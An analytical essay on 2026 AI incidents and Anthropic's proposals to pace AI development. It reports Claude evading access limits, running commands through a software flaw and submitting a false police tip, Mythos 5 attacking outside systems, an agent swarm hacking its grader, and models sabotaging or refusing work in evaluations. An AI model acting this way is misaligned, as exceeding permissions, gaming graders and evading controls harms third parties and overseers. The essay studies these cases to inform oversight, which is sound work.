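Anthropic disclosed a different set of cases on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

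Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. This seems fair, since getting around a paywall is closer to an employee borrowing a colleague's login than to an AI escaping human control. Nothing in the four categories suggests a hidden plan, and most of the cases look like a model treating a barrier as a problem to solve.

These cases are also useful as evidence because they are ordinary. The model was supposed to fetch a web page, so a sceptic can't dismiss its behaviour as the expected result of being asked to hack something, as they could when AISI tested Mythos 5. The cases suggest that a tendency to work around limits exists outside hacking exercises, at least at low stakes. They don't show how common it is, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks in which Claude respected the limits. They also don't show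 whether a model that evades a download limit would evade an attempt to shut it down.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune and The Business Times. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip that ends up as spam does little damage, but the delay matters for human control because people can't correct a system without knowing what it has done.

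*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company could do this whenever it liked, which is strong evidence that it still had control. But it restored safety by removing an ability, and that remedy becomes more disruptive as customers come to rely on AI agents that act on the live web.

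### Putting a number on the danger

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over safety, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that he considers the risk from current models low. He worries about *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

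The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Hubinger's has a deadline and Amodei's, as Nolan reports it, does not. Amodei's range is also wide, with an upper end two and a half times its lower end. Neither figure is specifically an estimate of loss of control, because people could also use AI to destroy humanity.

Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires. People who give a figure are judging how likely each step of an argument is, whether or not they write the steps down. The table illustrates this with invented figures for two imaginary forecasters. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

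| Step | Worried forecaster | Doubtful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build superintelligence within ten years | 70% | 40% |
| It has aims that conflict badly with people's survival | 40% | 15% |
| Nobody corrects or stops it in time | 50% | 20% |
| All three happen | 14% | 1.2% |

Neither forecaster holds an extreme view on any single step, yet one's final figure is almost twelve times the other's. The incidents of 2026 are reasons to revise some of these numbers. The replays suggest that alignment training doesn't reliably carry over to long tasks, which is a reason to raise the second number a little. AISI's quick response is a reason to lower the third, but only for systems like Mythos 5. The final figure depends heavily on how well people could stop something much cleverer than themselves, which is a matter of judgement.

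Hubinger's judgement deserves some weight because he works on the problem and is likely to know about models the public has not seen. It may also be skewed. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely than others to work in alignment, so a high figure from an alignment researcher partly reflects who enters the field. Similarly, people who choose to work on making AI more capable are likely to give lower figures. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" shows that someone well informed takes the danger very seriously, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a risk of 8% from one of 12%.

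### The charge of alarmism

The Associated Press reported that on 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, has accused people who give such warnings of alarmism. That charge does not imply deliberate deception, as "hoax" does, because an alarmist may sincerely believe in the danger he exaggerates.

Anthropic has a motive for a hoax, since warnings make its models sound impressive and strict rules might hurt smaller competitors more than Anthropic. But some of the most damaging evidence about Claude comes from AISI, a government body with no model to sell, and its replays also implicated OpenAI's models. Anthropic's disclosures about the police website and the government agencies were embarrassing, and it made them within weeks of its share sale. The charge of alarmism is harder to dismiss, because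 a sincere warning can still be wrong.

Some researchers doubt that AI systems would seek power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that people imagine it does because humans evolved as social animals that compete for status. This is a good objection to stories in which an AI system simply turns against humanity, but it is weaker against the case of Mythos 5, which attacked strangers to complete an exercise. The system didn't need a desire for power to do this, because the attack was a shortcut to completing its task and it gave too little weight to the harm to others.

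The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more practical objection in 2025. They argued that safety need not depend on a model's aims, because organizations can limit a system's permissions, monitor it, and keep it away from important decisions until it has proved reliable. AISI partly agrees. It writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and it has tightened its own security since July.

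These precautions work only if people apply them correctly. AISI, which specializes in testing dangerous models, left internet access on. Anthropic's evaluation partner meant to leave it off but made a mistake. On the Zero Energy network, a setup error helped OpenAI's models get past barriers, and no security team was watching. Ordinary organizations will probably make more such mistakes. All these errors can be fixed, so they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but the defence Narayanan and Kapoor propose has to work much better than it did in 2026.

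Sceptics can also point to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four frontier models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the work, which is inconvenient but visible. In the later tests, Mythos Preview sometimes continued sabotage, while Opus 4.7 never did. On this measure, models have not become steadily less trustworthy as they became more capable.

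The most difficult disagreement is about how much any simulated test can prove. If a model correctly describes its situation as a simulation, harming a simulated person may reveal no more about it than shooting an opponent in a video game reveals about the player. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because in July Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated. Their policy will sometimes make a harmless model look dangerous, but the alternative is to accept a model's own account of whether its victims exist.

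## How Amodei weighs the cures against the dangers

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases but could also kill everyone. He concludes that companies should keep building it, but more slowly than they could. He made the general case for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, about ten weeks before the Nasdaq speech. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, turned that case into proposals for legislation 11 days after he made the pledge at Nasdaq.

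### The argument in steps

Amodei doesn't number his premises, but his conclusion needs all of these:

1. AI would bring great benefits, especially in medicine, and nobody gets them if nobody builds it.
2. If careful developers stop, authoritarian states will build it anyway.
3. Building AI too fast could lead to catastrophe.
4. The size of that danger depends on how developers build AI, and extra time would let them make it much smaller.
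5. Developers can slow down without losing most of the benefits or their lead.

So they should build AI, but more slowly than they could.

The first two premises are separate reasons for building AI, and they are partly in tension. If authoritarian states would build it anyway, people might still get the cures after a careful company stopped, because a drug designed in China can work as well as one designed in America. But the company's decision to stop would change who held the power that comes with the technology. An agreement that stopped everyone would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but it would delay the cures for as long as it lasted.

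Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" through good choices about training, safeguards and when to hold a model back. In Part 2 he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. If the odds were fixed at 10%, waiting a year would leave them at 10% and the cures would arrive a year late.

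Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave a reason for such doubts on the day Part 2 appeared. In a memo quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, they warned that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". If they are right, good choices can make AI safe only up to some level of ability, and developers also have to decide where to stop.

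### What an extra year or two would buy

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that developers had to slow down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point of this trend *recursive self-improvement*, when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point, but the evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

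The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident led Amodei to warn about a swarm taking over the internet.

Amodei now favours slowing down, but when an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack are an example, since researchers could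 not have run them on a model too weak to carry out an attack.

An extra year or two would reduce the risk as much as he claims only if safety research progresses fast enough. If the risk is 10% and each year of research removes a fifth of what remains, two extra years would reduce it to 6.4%. To halve the risk in two years, researchers would have to remove about 29% of what remains each year. Nobody has measured this rate, and Amodei doesn't estimate it.

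He also wants time for the public to discuss how society should use AI. That time would be useful even without progress in alignment, but only if governments used it.

### Driving at 90 when 200 is possible

Amodei explained pacing to CNBC by comparing AI development to driving. Huamani reports him as saying that AI which helps to build AI is like letting a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour go 200. Anthropic's idea of pacing was to go "only" 90 for now and use the rest of the gain for "building the model in the right way".

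Ninety miles an hour is still 50% faster than the old speed, so AI paced in this sense would still improve faster than it used to. Suppose that at the old speed AI would take three years to reach a dangerous level. At 200 miles an hour it would take about 11 months, and at 90 it would take two years. The lower speed would add 13 months, roughly the extra year that Amodei hopes for. But if the dangerous level were only one year away at the old speed, slowing to 90 would add less than four and a half months. The numbers in the comparison aren't measurements, but slowing down adds less time the closer the danger is, whatever the true speeds are.

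The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared AI development to driving and reached a different conclusion. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) repeats his reaction to the September essay. He had imagined a car going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50, and had written, "You need to stop the car!" After reading Part 2, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

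The two comparisons differ mainly in how far the driver can see. Slowing down gives a driver on a clear road more time to react, but in fog it helps only if the driver can stop within the distance they can see. For AI, visibility depends on whether tests reveal that a model is dangerous before it can do serious damage. The danger is harder to detect in models that behave better when they recognize a test.

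### The proposals of 30 November

In Part 2, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Companies assess a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
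| Testing and auditing | The government or licensed outside testers examine models and can block both training and release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in some banks |
| A speed limit | Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Companies can't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security |

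He wants these rules in law because a company that slows down alone may lose its position to a competitor that doesn't. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. The power to block training would also provide the outside judge that his Nasdaq pledge lacks. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he thinks companies that obey the new rules should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

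Amodei compares the speed limit, the most unusual of these ideas, to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a company needs six months to build each generation, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle modestly. If AI cuts the work to two weeks, the wait could take up most of the cycle. The rule therefore gets stricter as self-improvement speeds up, without anyone changing it.

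The wait would add less than its full length to each cycle, though, because researchers could keep working at nearly the same pace with the previous model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait, the length Anthropic has adopted for itself, would delay it by 37.

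If the effect grew in proportion, a 90-day wait would add about 189 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. The estimate depends on one model of a process nobody has observed, and it covers only one of his five principles. The rule that ties ability to safety could add far more time, since it has no fixed length. But someone would have to set the levels and decide what counts as a matching gain in safety, which is harder than counting days.

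A longer wait would be another way to gain time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests starting at 10 days, possibly rising to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find. Developers would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. She also mentions a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, which would let only AI that finished training at least nine months earlier help with AI research. Researchers would have to use much older models, which would probably slow them down more.

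### What a year's delay would cost

If AI is going to bring cures, people will die waiting for them. The following example compares those deaths with the lives that delaying AI might save. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. The other figures in the example are illustrative.

Suppose AI's cures would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year. A one-year delay then causes 10 million deaths. Suppose also that developers use the year to cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. One per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people is 83 million, so the delay prevents an expected 83 million deaths. On these assumptions, it prevents more than eight times as many deaths as it causes.

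The next table shows a range of figures for the number of deaths that the cures would prevent. The last column shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce extinction risk to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

| Deaths the cures would prevent each year | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| 10 million | 10 million | 0.12 points |
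| 30 million | 30 million | 0.36 points |
| 60 million (every death) | 60 million | 0.72 points |

Even if AI could prevent every death in the world, delaying it by a year would be justified if that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That reduction would be worth even more if future generations count, because extinction would also prevent them from being born.

The result depends much more on how much a year of delay reduces the risk. In the worked example of the previous section, one imaginary forecaster put the risk at 14% and another at 1.2%. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, it saves about 116 million lives in expectation by the first forecaster's figures and about 10 million by the second's. If the cures would prevent 10 million deaths a year, the first forecaster should clearly accept the delay, while for the second it makes almost no difference.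 If a year of safety work removes only a hundredth of the risk, the second forecaster should reject the delay, and even by the first's figures it would save barely more lives than the cures would have saved in that year.

Amodei reportedly puts the risk that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%. If a year of work cut that risk by a tenth, it would save an expected 83 million to about 208 million lives, more than the cures could save in a year even if they prevented every death. His case for pacing therefore follows from his own estimates, as long as the time is useful.

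But a delay could also increase the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead. If the risk rose by one percentage point, the world would lose an expected 83 million lives, in addition to the 10 million lost waiting for cures. This is why Amodei puts so much emphasis on making every company slow down together.

The example probably overstates the medical harm from pacing. Medical researchers could go on using existing models while developers held back new ones, and human trials would take as long as before. A year's slowdown in AI might therefore delay many cures by less than a year. Any delay would still lead to deaths among people who are already ill, and they might reasonably object to dying so that others could be safer. If the cures would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a delay of even Gould and Bostock's 126 days would mean about 3.5 million more deaths.

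### How much risk longer lives would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked the related question of how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. In his simplest example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop for good.

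The answer depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. The 1% annual risk is then as bad as losing 6% of their consumption each year, which is less than the 10% they gain, so they should go ahead. As they get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to further growth. After 40 years the risk is as bad as losing 10% of their consumption, and they should stop. By then they would be about 55 times as rich, but there would have been roughly a one in three chance of everyone dying along the way. If the annual risk were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12% from the start, more than they gain, and they should never use AI.

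That example assumes doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If extra money loses its value faster than that, as many economists think, people should be far more cautious. Under one standard assumption, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. Even unlimited wealth would not justify a large gamble, because more money adds little once someone has everything they want.

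Jones finds that if AI also halved the death rate, even these cautious people should accept a one-off extinction risk of around 25 to 30%. An extra ten years of good health can be worth about as much as the ten years before, whereas a second car adds less to someone's life than the first did. The benefit is also of the same kind as the loss, since people would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

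Amodei promises medical progress above all, and in Jones's model that is the benefit most likely to justify a large risk. But Jones's simple example assumes that the yearly risk is fixed, which Amodei denies. Someone might accept a 25% risk if there were no alternative, but that is no reason to accept it if a year's work could reduce it to 20%. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones allowed spending to lower the risk and found that spending at least 1% of national income on this each year would be justified under most of the assumptions he considered.

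In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether and when to build superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive now. He compares them to patients with a fatal condition who are offered a risky operation, because without superintelligence they will all eventually die. If AI could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds, they might live about 1,400 years on average, compared with perhaps 40 more years without it. Their life expectancy would then rise even if there were a 97% chance that AI would kill them all.

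That figure depends on AI stopping ageing, which goes far beyond the compressed century. Amodei has said AI might double the human lifespan. Someone with 40 years left would then have about 120 years left, and by Bostrom's rule they should accept a risk of up to 67%. That is still enormous, partly because Bostrom leaves out future generations. Someone who thinks it matters whether humanity survives would set the limit far lower.

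Such figures don't mean that developers should hurry, however. A patient who would accept a 60% chance of dying in surgery should still wait a month if the surgeon is improving quickly and the disease is slow. Similarly, people alive today should wait for superintelligence as long as each extra year lowers the danger by more than their chance of dying in that year, which is about 0.7% on average. People who are old or ill have a higher chance of dying, so they have reason to want superintelligence sooner than a healthy 20-year-old does.

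Under many of the assumptions he tried, Bostrom found it best to move quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This agrees with Amodei's view that safety researchers learn most from very capable models. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His results support a well-timed slowdown, but not necessarily the timing Amodei has chosen.

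### Objections to slowing down

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause could turn a short delay into a very long one. AI progress depends on enormous investment, and investors are easily frightened. If they left, it would be hard to bring them back, and progress would depend mainly on the slow improvement of computer chips. The writer thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive would die in the ordinary way.

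In the example above, if the cures prevented 10 million deaths a year, a 20-year delay would result in 200 million deaths, so it would need to cut extinction risk by about 2.4 percentage points to make up for them. The delay might still be worth it, but a country that intended to wait one year would not have chosen it. The objection is weaker against pacing than against a pause. At 90 miles an hour, companies would still release better products every year, and investors would have less reason to leave.

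David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use rules to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many small companies that customize models for businesses cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 40% for one with $50 million.

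Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt the smaller company. Whether the exemption lasts depends on how the law defines the frontier. In October Sacks criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that now covers only the largest companies could cover many start-ups in a few years. Lawmakers could avoid this by raising the threshold regularly or by defining the frontier relative to the best models of the day.

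A wide exemption for start-ups also has a drawback, because the law would then do little about a downloadable model that was good at biology. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

*AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told Amodei to slow down without waiting for permission. Sacks also thought that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Anthropic believes in pacing, but Amodei says that one company's restraint does little if its rivals speed past it, and that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's help. Anthropic could still do more alone than it has.

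Some critics who want regulation also distrust Amodei's role in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition could lead to the worst outcomes, but asks why the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown might help the leader stay ahead. Part 2 addresses some of this criticism because it would let outsiders stop a company's training, but Anthropic would still have had a large role in writing the rules.

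### The case for stopping

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that Part 2 is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. The group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and the government to then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and he expects that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown.

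Others think there is too little time for Amodei's approach. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has said AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence might arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows down. If companies don't solve alignment while AI rapidly improves itself, he thinks avoiding catastrophe will often require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. Congress passed no new law in the 11 weeks between Amodei's two essays, so a plan that depends on legislation could easily come too late.

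In Part 2, Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

The benefits are a good reason not to stop AI development for ever, but a weaker reason not to pause it for a few years. In the example above, if the cures prevented 10 million deaths a year, a five-year pause would lead to 50 million deaths. It would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.6 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10% or more and thinks five years of research would halve it should want the pause, despite those deaths.

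The argument about authoritarian states is stronger, but it creates a problem for Amodei's own plan. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If China kept going while the United States slowed down by the year or two he hopes for, the United States would use up that lead and perhaps fall behind. So his plan, like a pause, needs either an agreement with China or some way to slow China down. He proposes both, through safety talks and tighter export controls on advanced chips. Lifland thinks Part 2 says too little about international coordination, given how much depends on it.

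A short American slowdown is still easier to arrange than a long worldwide pause. If waiting 60 to 90 days caused a delay of about four to six months, the United States might keep part of its lead. Amodei's proposals are therefore most feasible when they provide the least extra time. Gaining the year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the danger would probably require much of the same diplomacy as a worldwide pause.

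His last reason is that developers can build AI safely, though he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind. Anyone who believes that good choices can make AI safe can blame each failure, including the attack on the software project in July, on a bad choice that developers can avoid next time. The more failures Amodei explains that way, the harder it becomes to say what would make him stop.

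## Whether Anthropic can keep its pledge as a listed company

On 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed and would not give in to business or political pressure. If he came to doubt that its next model was safe, holding it back could cost other people money, including everyone who bought shares that day. Whether Anthropic can keep the promise depends on who decides, who can overrule them, and how long a delay the company can afford.

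### Who decides that a model is safe

The prospectus doesn't specify whose "confidence" counts under the pledge. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to leave decisions about risky releases to the board. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so the trust doesn't make these decisions. Executives decide how to build and release Claude under the board's supervision, so Amodei's own confidence probably counts first.

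The board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Neither is an AI researcher, so they would have to rely largely on Anthropic's own scientists to judge whether a model was safe.

OpenAI's rules are clearer on this point. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But a safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker traces this power to an agreement with California's attorney general, so it would be harder for OpenAI to remove the power quietly.

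### What the law requires

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes similar aims from other AI companies. Google DeepMind states its aim on its website, while Anthropic's has legal force because it is in the company's certificate of incorporation.

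Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explains the difference that benefit corporation status makes in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, Twitter's directors could not refuse just because they distrusted him with a public forum. Directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. Similarly, if Anthropic's directors held back a profitable model for safety reasons, shareholders would struggle to argue that the directors had broken their duty.

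But the law would also protect directors who released the model. They could say they had weighed the risk against the cures it might help find, and a court would be reluctant to overrule their judgment. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh these interests. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That was about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the closing price on 20 November. Plenty of investors own that many, but they have less reason than anyone to complain that a model came out too soon. A person the model harmed could sue over the harm, but not over the directors' failure to weigh the risk.

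Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains that benefit-corporation status allows directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. The company created the trust to provide that accountability.

### How the trust and the founders share power

Anthropic has five main classes of share, and most of them exist to separate votes from money.

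| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
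| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders' single share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells. Unless most of the founders agree on how to use it, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The founders therefore control three board seats as long as most of them agree, and the trust controls the majority of seats.

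The trust has five trustee seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. They must notify a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei. The founders also helped select the original trustees. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". One of the newest trustees is the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, as Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

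The trust has not always had its majority in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October, leaving its directors equal in number to the others. The company's charter let the chief executive break a tie, so Amodei had the deciding vote if the two groups disagreed. The trustees could prevent this by filling the fourth seat, but their right to elect a majority offers no protection until they use it.

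The agreement that governs the trust is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important company decisions, but that Anthropic has not disclosed the terms. This power may cover only matters such as a sale of the company. If it also covered dangerous training runs, the pledge would be much stronger, and Anthropic would have a strong reason to publish the terms.

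### How the trust could end

McQue reports that dissolving the trust would require the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told her that a dispute over safety might lead to this. If the trustees wanted to delay a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests and the founders disagreed, he said, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and remove the trust's control. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way.

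Outside investors can't remove the trust by themselves. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an earlier arrangement in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for investors. The founders must now agree unanimously, so any one of them can save the trust by refusing, even if every outside investor wants it gone.

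The best argument for the structure is that shareholders can't dismiss Amodei for delaying a model, would probably lose if they sued him for it, and can't abolish the trust without him. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, notes that ordinary shareholders may have little practical influence, which would reassure someone who trusts Amodei and worries about Wall Street.

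It is much less reassuring to someone who worries that the founders will be overconfident. The trustees could replace directors, and the new directors could replace Amodei, but a decision about releasing a model may take only days. The trustees would have to learn of the problem, understand it and act before the model was released. They would also be opposing the people who know most about the model.

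At OpenAI, employees and investors got a board decision reversed without needing a vote. The board had full legal power to dismiss Altman and did so on 17 November 2023, but he was back within four days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that they had acted because trust had broken down, not over AI safety, so the case didn't test a decision made on safety grounds.

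### Pressure without votes

Investors who can't vote Amodei out can still sell their shares. Tallarita expects the share price to react if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, which would give investors a reason to press the company. The price has already been volatile. The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the shares fell below the $83 offer price within days of the listing.

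A lower share price takes no cash from Anthropic, which already has the money from the sale. It matters more if the company needs to raise money again. Zinner reports that Anthropic estimates it will keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. Mowshowitz put the cash it already had at $131 billion. The total is roughly $248 billion, while only about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months from 30 September.

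Anthropic can therefore afford a short delay. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If holding a model back for three months cost Anthropic 25% of that, it would lose $4.2 billion, less than 2% of its cash. Amodei's claim that the sale puts Anthropic in a better position to do the right thing is correct for a delay of this length.

A long delay would be harder for Anthropic to afford. It has committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. After using all its cash, it would still need about $650 billion, which is almost ten years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, even if it spent nothing on salaries. The contracts run for many years and make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, reports that quarterly growth had already slowed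 from 144% to 47%. If Anthropic spent a year or two without a better model to sell, as the more ambitious kind of pacing might require, it would have to renegotiate those contracts or raise money from investors it had just disappointed.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. Google, Amazon and the chip makers hold shares without general votes, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on certain financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

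### What wealth does to the staff

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, McQue reports, and each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If the $232 billion excludes the founders, the average is about $44 million per employee, though holdings must be very unequal. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would then mean an average paper loss of $4.4 million. Employees other than founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

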